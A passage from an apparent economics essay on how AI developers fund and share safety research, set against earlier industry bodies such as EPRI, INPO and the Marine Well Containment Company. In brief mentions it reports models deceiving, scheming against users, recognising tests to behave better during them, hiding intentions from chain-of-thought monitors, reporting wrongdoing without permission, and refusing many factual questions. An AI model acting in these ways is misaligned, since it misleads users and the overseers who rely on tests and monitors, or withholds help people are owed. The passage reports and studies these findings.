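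Business stealing is one explanation for the cuts. Once utilities expected to compete for customers, research that lowered everyone's costs gave none of them an advantage, and a utility that paid for it would have higher costs than one that did not. But with competition, utilities could also no longer count on customers to cover the dues, which gave managers a reason to cut them even if no rival stood to benefit. Much of the cutting came before most customers could choose a supplier, so managers were responding to what they expected, and perhaps to general uncertainty about how the new markets would work. The timing of the cuts is not enough to separate these causes.

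AI developers have always competed, and no regulator has ever guaranteed that they could recover what they spend on safety research. If business stealing was the main reason EPRI lost funding, the rivalry between AI developers is a serious obstacle to pooling research. If the main reason was the loss of guaranteed recovery, a levy on every developer might fund that research without reducing competition.

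INPO went through the same market changes and kept all its members. Business stealing is less of a problem for its work, since a utility gains little from a rival's accident and may have to close its own reactors because of the public reaction. An operator that left would also put its insurance at risk, whereas EPRI had no comparable way to keep its members. The contrast suggests that competition does more damage to general research, whose benefits are spread out and slow to arrive, than to work that protects companies from one another's failures, and AI safety research includes both kinds.

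### Who paid in each case

| Record | Who paid | Share of the benefit | Could payers shut others out? | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1964 | Every member, with 71% from the United States | United States had 60% of combined output | Hardly at all | The members are governments |
| Marine Well Containment Company | Four founders equally, then ten owners, plus fees | The ten drilled about 70% of deepwater wells | Yes, by contract | Asked drillers to show they had containment equipment |
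| INPO | All operators, by number of reactors | The whole US industry | From its findings, but not from its effect on the industry's reputation | Inspects plants and can close them |
| EPRI | Most large utilities, roughly by size | Much of the US industry | Partly | Let utilities pass on dues, then opened markets |

Only NATO had a member that paid for most of the good, and even there the smaller countries contributed more than the simplest version of Olson's theory predicts. The companies all divided the cost, though by different formulas. In each case a company knew that others were paying too, and a government had either demanded action or threatened to take over the job. None of these companies resembles a leading AI developer that publishes a method without asking its rivals for anything.

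That may be because the goods were different. A containment system needs ships and crews on call, and an inspection service has to keep inspecting. A published safety method doesn't need that upkeep, so one developer can supply the whole industry without running an organisation. So the lack of single payers in these records is weaker evidence against a privileged group for cheap methods and tools than against one for expensive, continuing programmes.

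The three industrial bodies also came after visible failures: a blackout, a meltdown and a blowout. The danger of a blowout was no greater in July 2010 than in March, but companies and officials had seen the damage one could do. AI developers cannot wait for a catastrophe, so they would have to act on a smaller warning.

The effect of such a warning can also fade. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry promised substantial funds for spill response research, partly through a new body called the Marine Spill Response Corporation. The commission found that companies soon forgot those commitments. When Macondo blew out, both the industry and the government had invested too little in containment technology, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010).

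### Goods that nobody supplied

Anyone who looks for examples of shared safety work by starting with well-known organisations will find mostly cases in which somebody paid. The Marine Well Containment Company is easy to find because it has members, a budget and a chief executive who testifies before Congress. A containment system should have existed in 2009, but few people outside the industry noticed its absence until oil was flowing into the Gulf.

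*Changing Business as Usual* also describes cases in which companies failed to maintain shared research or effective safety standards. A professor of petroleum engineering told Congress in 2010 that the oil industry had eliminated most of the research capabilities that had once let it expand into deep water. Industry officials told the commission that safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and main lobbyist, had come to reflect what almost every company could easily achieve. Electric utilities relied on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash after political opposition blocked regulation, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The utility industry had built INPO but did not build anything as effective for coal ash, perhaps because one company's spill did not threaten to close everyone else's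 plants.

A fairer test would be to list known dangers and check which ones an industry had prepared for before an accident. Large oil companies had plenty of money in early 2010, and a few of them drilled a large part of the Gulf's deepwater wells. They already had the technology for the capping stacks that would have shortened the Deepwater Horizon spill.

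## What leading developers have paid into shared safety research

Unlike the oil companies, AI developers have begun to pay for some protection before a catastrophe. Since 2023 several have funded outside researchers, through joint funds and their own programmes. These grants are the easiest contribution to count, because companies usually announce them, but they are probably not the largest. Developers also pay their own staff to write papers and build tools that rivals can use, and they seldom reveal what that work costs.

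### From one clear leader to three

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival sold a model as capable, and Google and Anthropic took about a year to catch up. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023. Meta began releasing its Llama models as open weights that year, which let other people download and run them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1. By late 2026 OpenAI shared the lead with Anthropic and Google, and at least five other developers were behind them.

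The ranking of the top developers has also changed. In the early-2025 valuations that Trout cites, OpenAI was worth five times as much as Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking private funding at about $1.4 trillion. On those figures, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined value fell from 83 to 41 percent in less than two years. In Olson's theory, the member with the largest share bears the cost, but in this industry that member may change during a research programme.

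Each developer's share of the whole industry is much harder to work out. Alphabet and Meta do not report what their AI models earn separately from their advertising and other businesses. Computing power is no easier to assign, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs from larger companies. A Google chip training a model for Anthropic could reasonably count towards either company's share.

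The industry has also grown so quickly that a developer could lose market share and still have far more to protect. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. Most of the newcomers also brought their own money, so their entry did more than divide a fixed stake among more firms. In the earlier example of entry, a leader had as much reason to pay for safety research as before if its new rivals found new customers.

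### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. That October, they and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at more than $10 million and lists four philanthropic donors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum has not published how much each donor gave. If the four companies had split $10 million equally, each would have paid $2.5 million, but their average was probably lower because the philanthropists also contributed.

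The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. The fund began in April 2024 by approaching chosen researchers instead of inviting applications, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The researchers were to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the fund promised to publish the results on its website, so the work counts as shared safety research. The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, which excluded unreleased models, where a new danger would first appear. Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, dates the first group of grantees to November 2024.

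Late in 2024 the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent testing and synthetic content. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The grants total more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats that mimic known proteins, and SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

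The change of administrator removed an independent organisation between the companies and the people who study their products. The companies' own association now controls the money. Nothing in the list of grantees suggests that the association has avoided awkward subjects, since the list includes work on scheming agents, which a developer would be unlikely to choose for good publicity.

No more than about half of the original $10 million can have been left after the second round, even before subtracting what the first round used. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It gave the fund's size as more than $10 million in both April 2024 and December 2025, so donors seem to have added little in between. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024, but the only companies it names as donors are still the four founders. US nuclear operators pay INPO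 every year by a fixed formula. The Forum has published no such formula for the AI Safety Fund, and a company could apparently give once and stop.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, started a larger fund in July 2025, the Alignment Project, to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began with over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, charities, and British and Canadian public bodies. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined, and the total rose to £27 million, or about $36 million.

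OpenAI is the only company in the coalition with a published contribution, $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is 21 percent of the total. National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* describes Microsoft's pledge as undisclosed, but if the new partners supplied all of the additional £12 million, Microsoft gave at most about £6.4 million. The contributions from Anthropic and Amazon could be anything from a token sum to several million pounds.

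Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million. Some presumably weren't good enough, but judging by these numbers, the supply of outside researchers was not yet the main limit. That supports the earlier assumption that each extra dollar of grants buys about as much research as the last, at least for sums of this size.

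In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said its grant would let the project fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted, and that OpenAI would have no influence over the selection. It also argued that developers have no special advantage in many kinds of theoretical work, and that outside researchers with different assumptions would be valuable if today's leading methods failed. A company that wants safer AI may therefore get more for its money by paying outsiders than by hiring another employee to follow its existing plans.

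OpenAI contributed despite Britain's public funding, although a group member that gets a good for free is supposed to cut its own spending. The public money may even have helped, because the AI Security Institute already had an expert panel and a stock of reviewed proposals. But the arrangement has not proved lasting. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

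### Grants that companies make alone

A company that runs its own programme comes closer to Olson's privileged member, because it doesn't wait for anyone else to pay. In December 2023 OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt began the Superalignment Fast Grants, which fund research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches $10M grants for superhuman AI safety and alignment research* lists grants of $100,000 to $2 million for laboratories and non-profit organisations, and fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. OpenAI has since added a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, but gives no total budget.

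Anthropic runs a similar scheme. Almeida (2026) reports that its fellows receive $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month of computing power. A place costs roughly $125,000, not counting the time Anthropic staff spend mentoring, and 80 places would cost about as much as the whole AI Safety Fund. More than 80 percent of the first group published research, and more than 40 percent later joined Anthropic. The programme lets Anthropic try out possible employees, which might be worth the cost even if none of the papers made a catastrophe less likely.

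In June 2026 Google DeepMind invited proposals for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offers up to $10 million jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. Neither that announcement nor the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* specifies how much Google is contributing. The subject suits shared research unusually well because no developer can remove the danger by improving its own agents alone, and a company that kept the findings to itself would gain little from them while everyone else's agents kept misbehaving.

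The largest sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation that controls OpenAI. On 24 March 2026, it pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Later that year, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was completing more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. Only part of that will pay for shared safety research, because the programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The Foundation has not published how the money is divided, but an equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, nearly as much as the entire Alignment Project. The Foundation intends the model safety money for independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research.

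Companies have committed far more money to research on other subjects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects, 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) adds $5 million for research on teenagers. Both subjects matter, but neither grant is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Lost jobs and harm to children are already political problems for AI companies, so research on them may win public goodwill sooner than research on catastrophic risks.

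### The sums beside revenue

The table compares each programme's full amount with Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

| Programme | Announced | Who paid | Total | Share of $17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Four companies and philanthropists | Over $10 million | 0.06% |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | 0.06% |
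| Alignment Project | July 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI ($7.5 million), three other companies, governments and private funders | About $36 million | 0.21% |
| Multi-agent safety research | June 2026 | Google and partners | Up to $10 million | 0.06% |
| AI resilience grants | 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | 0.76% |

Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $7.7 million an hour, so it took in the equivalent of the AI Safety Fund in an hour and 20 minutes. The first four programmes add up to about $66 million over three years, less than nine hours of Anthropic's revenue. These comparisons overstate the developers' generosity, because governments and charities supplied part of the money and Anthropic is only one of the companies that could pay.

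Anthropic's revenue does not show how much money it had to spare, since it had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. It was also a far smaller company when it helped to create the AI Safety Fund. As recently as the third quarter of 2025, ten million dollars was about 0.7 percent of its quarterly revenue. The fund stayed the same size during a year in which Anthropic grew twelvefold.

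The $10 million fund is small compared with what the developers could lose. A company that stood to lose $2 trillion in a catastrophe would break even on paying for the whole fund if the research lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 0.0005 percentage points, or one in 200,000. A company that believed the fund would do that much good could have paid for it alone and doubled it later. Either the leading developers expect very little from outside research, or they are buying less of it than their own interests would justify.

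### Standards and audits in autumn 2026

Developers' joint plans from autumn 2026 concern rules and inspections. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

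The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. At the end of September, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan, with a tentative name and no stated enforcement powers.

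金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the fullest description of the proposed authority's work. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, and decide who is qualified to audit models and laboratories. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department does now.

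None of these reported duties is a commitment to pay for research. Hassabis wrote that such a body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, but the money was for skilled staff and the computing power to run large-scale tests. New testing methods would count as shared safety research if the authority published them, but certificates for auditors would not.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more members. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of protection:

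- controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

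The accord's reported terms include no research fund and no formula for sharing costs. Each signatory would pay to check its own models, which is in-house safety work. That may be why the accord attracted Meta and xAI, neither of which is among the named donors to the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project. A company that pays for its own audit gets a safer product and a better reputation without giving anything to a competitor.

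Audits and standards could help where grants cannot, by pushing the least careful company to use safety methods it would otherwise ignore. They may also create demand for research, because auditors need reliable tests. The oil industry's experience suggests that this demand can be narrow, since drillers satisfied their regulator mostly by modifying existing equipment.

Smaller developers have reason to distrust standards that their largest rivals write. In September the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a company that expects the rules to favour its competitors is unlikely to help pay for the organisation that sets them.

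### Do the largest developers pay more than their share?

Testing whether the largest developers pay disproportionately, as Olson would predict, requires knowing each company's payment and its stake. Of the companies' payments to the two joint funds, only OpenAI's payment to the Alignment Project is public.

Even if Anthropic's payment were known, whether it gave at a higher rate than OpenAI would depend on which valuations are used. By the valuations the two companies sought in September 2026, Anthropic would have had to pay about £8 million to match OpenAI's rate of giving, more than half of what the whole coalition raised at the project's launch. By the early-2025 valuations, which are closer to when Anthropic joined, it would have had to pay about £1.1 million. A payment of £3 million would therefore be above OpenAI's rate by the older valuations but below it by the newer ones.

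Google's record counts against the prediction, at least for the Alignment Project. Its parent company, Alphabet, was worth several times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined in early 2025, but Google isn't among the project's named backers. It does support the AI Safety Fund and the research on multi-agent safety. Much of Alphabet's value might survive an AI catastrophe, so Google's payments could be small relative to the whole company but large relative to what it has at risk.

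### Small companies and absent ones

Anthropic contributed to the AI Safety Fund in 2023, although it was easily the smallest of the four companies behind the fund, which included Google and Microsoft, two of the most valuable companies in the world. The simplest version of Olson's theory predicts that Anthropic would have paid nothing. If the four companies paid equal amounts, as the founders of the Marine Well Containment Company did, Anthropic paid by far the most relative to its size. It may instead have paid a few hundred thousand dollars, which would fit Olson's theory far better.

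Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not among the named donors to either joint fund, though they may support researchers in other ways. Meta is also a poor example of a small member exploiting a large one, because its advertising profits could have paid for either fund many times over.

Many of the Alignment Project's donors are governments and charities, which have no share in the industry's profits and care about harm to people outside the AI companies. Their contributions make it hard to tell what the developers would have done alone. The developers might have given less because they expected governments to step in, or more because a respected public body offered to choose the projects.

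### More rivals and larger sums

Payments have not fallen in dollar terms as the number of competitors has grown. The two 2023 programmes totalled about $20 million. The Alignment Project raised about another $20 million at its launch in 2025. In 2026, new pledges to the project and Google's call for proposals totalled as much as $26 million. Including the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants would raise the 2026 total to about $156 million.

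Excluding the Foundation, the sums have stayed nearly flat over a period in which Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a single year, and they have fallen steeply as a fraction of the industry's earnings. Fragmentation could be the reason, as the theory suggests. But a company might also have moved its money from outside grants to its own published research, or decided that it could usefully support only a few dozen good projects a year.

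Three years of announcements from one industry are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the number of rivals, the size of the market, the capabilities of the models and the public's fear of them all rose together. A better test would compare one developer's payments before and after a sudden change in its competition, such as DeepSeek's release in January 2025. That would require annual figures for each company's grants, which developers do not publish.

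### When conviction matters more than size

Nvidia would be an unusually good candidate for a privileged member if only size and position mattered. It sells chips to most of the leading developers, so a catastrophe that ended the industry would hurt it no matter whose model was responsible. It would also lose little if a shared safety method helped one of its customers overtake another. Yet Nvidia is not among the named donors to either joint fund. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", and a company whose leader dismisses the danger has little reason to pay to reduce it.

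Anthropic paid when it had much less to lose, and it backed the Alignment Project seven months before OpenAI, which was then the more valuable company. Its founders started the company, and many of its staff joined, because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Commercial motives probably also played a part, since a reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell its models and recruit. Concern about safety and commercial interest are hard to tell apart in a company that built its brand on caution, but Anthropic's size in 2023 does not explain why it gave when larger companies did not.

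The OpenAI Foundation also has reasons to make grants beyond the value of its stake in OpenAI. Its stated purpose is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, so it can consider harm to outsiders that an ordinary shareholder would ignore. It has appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the 2017 human feedback method, to its board, and says he takes the possibility of catastrophic risks from advanced AI seriously.

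A company's convictions can change when the people who hold them leave. In May 2024, five months after OpenAI announced its Superalignment grants, the two leaders of its Superalignment team left and the company disbanded the team.

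## What developers have published and released free

A developer can also contribute to shared safety research by giving away research it did for its own models. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on a safety test for its next model and would have built the test whatever its rivals did. Tidying the code and writing instructions for outsiders costs another $200,000. If rivals' use of the test is worth $20 million to the industry, a developer would need more than 25 percent of that benefit to justify building the test for the industry's sake, but only a little more than 1 percent to justify releasing a test it already has. Companies that would never fund research for their rivals may therefore be willing to publish their own if they don't lose much business by doing so.

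### Who publishes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, provides the best recent count of developers' published safety research in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine companies. The count includes technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, and excludes papers on capabilities or hallucinations.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
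|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

The three leading developers published 90 percent of these papers. Four of the six followers published none, much as Olson would expect of small members. Meta published only nine, which is hard to explain by a lack of money.

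Output has grown since 2023, even though the number of serious competitors has also grown. The total held steady in 2025 only because Anthropic nearly doubled its output, offsetting a drop from 29 papers to 21 at the other companies combined. Anthropic was then worth far less than OpenAI or Google's parent company, so the developer with the most money at stake did not make up the shortfall.

Small changes in the table mean little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute extended it, so some of the changes after that may come from the switch in compilers. A short technical note also counts as much as a year's work by a large team.

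The count depends even more on how safety research is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a much broader definition and found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 2020 to March 2025, about 12 percent of the 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. An older survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Stein-Perlman summarised on LessWrong, found 80 relevant papers from the three leading developers between January 2022 and July 2024. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), none of these papers dealt specifically with the safety of interacting AI systems or with controlling a model that might not share its developer's aims. Through MATS, a training programme for people entering the field, staff from all three companies now mentor outside researchers on controlling such models.

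DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have not published safety papers, but they help safety researchers by releasing their models' weights. DeepSeek has also released copies saved partway through training. Researchers can use all of these for experiments that a company selling access over the internet would not allow. But anyone else can use the weights to remove a model's safeguards, so releasing them helps safety research but does not clearly reduce risk.

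### How many people do the work

Companies reveal even less about staff than about papers. The Future of Life Institute asked them how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". That team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't say how large they were.

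In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The news digest Mentat, summarizing the column in *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. According to the digest, the counting method is undisclosed and the column does not define a safety role, so the total could be much too high or too low.

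A rough estimate suggests that the work developers release free is worth more than grants. If those 373 people cost an average of $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, their employers spend about $187 million a year on them. If a third of their work became public, that share would cost about $62 million a year, nearly as much as the four grant programmes' total of about $66 million over three years.

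Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research functions under a new vice-president in July 2026. The merger could bring safety work closer to the people who build the models. But it may also make safety work harder to count, and it makes it easier for OpenAI to move staff to other projects without outsiders noticing.

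### Petri, a free tool for testing models

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. The user describes a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud, and an AI agent plays the people and software in it over a long conversation with the model under test. Petri scores and summarises the model's behaviour. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model with minutes of hands-on work. In the first trials, on 14 leading models, Petri found examples of deception and of models reporting wrongdoing without permission, according to The Decoder.

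Petri's code is open source and free to download, though users must pay for the computing power to run it. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, a free testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the institute has since used Petri in its own research. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic therefore had reason to pay for most of the tool even if no rival had ever used it.

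Petri needs more upkeep than a published method because models can learn to recognise a test and behave better during it. Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and measures to make conversations more realistic. Version 3.0 followed in May with an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can test a model with the same instructions and software it has in real use.

With that release, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (not the Meridian Institute, which once ran the AI Safety Fund). Rivals may trust a test more when a competitor doesn't control it. But Meridian Labs now has to find the people and money to keep Petri useful, and others can free ride on that maintenance as easily as on the original research.

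### Gemma Scope and the inside of a model

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, helps researchers study what happens inside a language model. A model's internal activity consists of numbers that people can't read directly. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break this activity into features, using only a few at a time. Many of the features match recognisable ideas. The autoencoders cover two of Google's free Gemma 2 models, and anyone may reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the source.

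Training the autoencoders took about 15 percent as much computing power as training the larger of those two models, more than most universities could supply. Neuronpedia, a free website, lets people explore the features without running anything. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second version for its newer Gemma 3 models.

Google lost little business from the release, because Gemma is a small free model and the company kept private the internals of Gemini, the model it sells. In March 2025 the same research team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. Publishing such a result attracts few customers, but it can save other laboratories from spending money on the same unsuccessful approach.

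### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more questions but also got more wrong. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users do harm.

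Each company gave the other access and staff time and got an outside check in return. That is closer to the bargaining Olson expected of a group with two large members than to one member paying for everyone. Either company could also threaten to end the exchange by withdrawing access, which wouldn't work against rivals who had already downloaded a free tool. The exercise, which Anthropic called a pilot, didn't commit either company to another round.

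OpenAI has since begun to publish more work in progress. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had started an Alignment Blog in December 2025 and released its tests of how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI discourages training a model on how good that reasoning looks, because the model might learn to hide its intentions. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally trained some released models this way. It had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage. The disclosure was slightly embarrassing for OpenAI, but it could help rivals avoid the same mistake.

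### Information for members only

Developers also exchange safety information that they don't publish. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the forum's six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

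The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of successful attacks on safeguards. They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. The update does not report how much each member contributed or whether any model became safer as a result, so it is weak evidence about who pays.

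Information that stays among members is a club good, like the Gulf of Mexico's containment system. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing a working attack would help attackers as well as developers. But SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members, and some of them have the weakest safeguards. The Forum planned a trial exchange with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. If it goes ahead, the members will be helping competitors that pay nothing towards the Forum, which would be hard to explain unless the members expected those competitors' failures to hurt them.

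The Frontier Model Forum makes its more general work available to everyone. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as biological risk and outside assessment. One brief concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's answers without permission. Members have a safety interest in stopping this, and also a commercial one, because they can lose customers to the copy.

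### What developers hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

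Most of this concerned AI research in general, but some of it bears on safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Outsiders might have used either kind to judge how reliable the models were. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to publish research exposing weaknesses in each other's models.

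The stricter rules had no obvious effect on the number of safety papers. Google DeepMind published 11 in 2024, nine in 2025 and seven in the first five months of 2026. These figures leave out papers that researchers never submitted because they expected a refusal, and they don't show which papers came out six months late.

Google promised at an international summit to report on its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reports that the company nonetheless released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model, and published a six-page version three weeks later. British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust.

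The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from departures. Miles Brundage, who wrote a 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield on cooperation between AI companies, later led policy research at OpenAI and resigned, citing constraints on publishing, according to the newsletter Memorandum. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Without knowing what the information was, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was suppressing a safety finding or protecting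 an ordinary trade secret.

Developers are more consistently secretive about how they make models capable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that companies increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and model sizes.

### Why developers publish

A developer might publish safety research to protect its stake from a catastrophe, to gain joint products such as recruits and reputation, to satisfy researchers who want their work to be public, or to comply with the law. These motives lead to different predictions about which developers publish and whether they publish findings that would also help a rival commercially.

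| Motive | Who should publish most | Findings that help rivals commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a catastrophe | Developers with the most to lose | Published if the added protection is worth more than the lost business |
| Recruits and reputation | Developers that sell or hire on their record of safety | Usually withheld, unless the credit outweighs the lost business |
| Researchers' wish to publish | Developers that depend on scarce safety researchers | Researchers push for release and managers resist |
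| Legal duties | Every developer the law covers, to a similar minimum | Withheld wherever the law protects trade secrets |

Of the things developers release, the law explains research the least. Rules in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how a company manages severe risks, and to review it every year. They do not require developers to share new methods or tools. xAI has published a framework but none of the papers in the institute's count, so a company can apparently meet the growing demand for documents without contributing any research.

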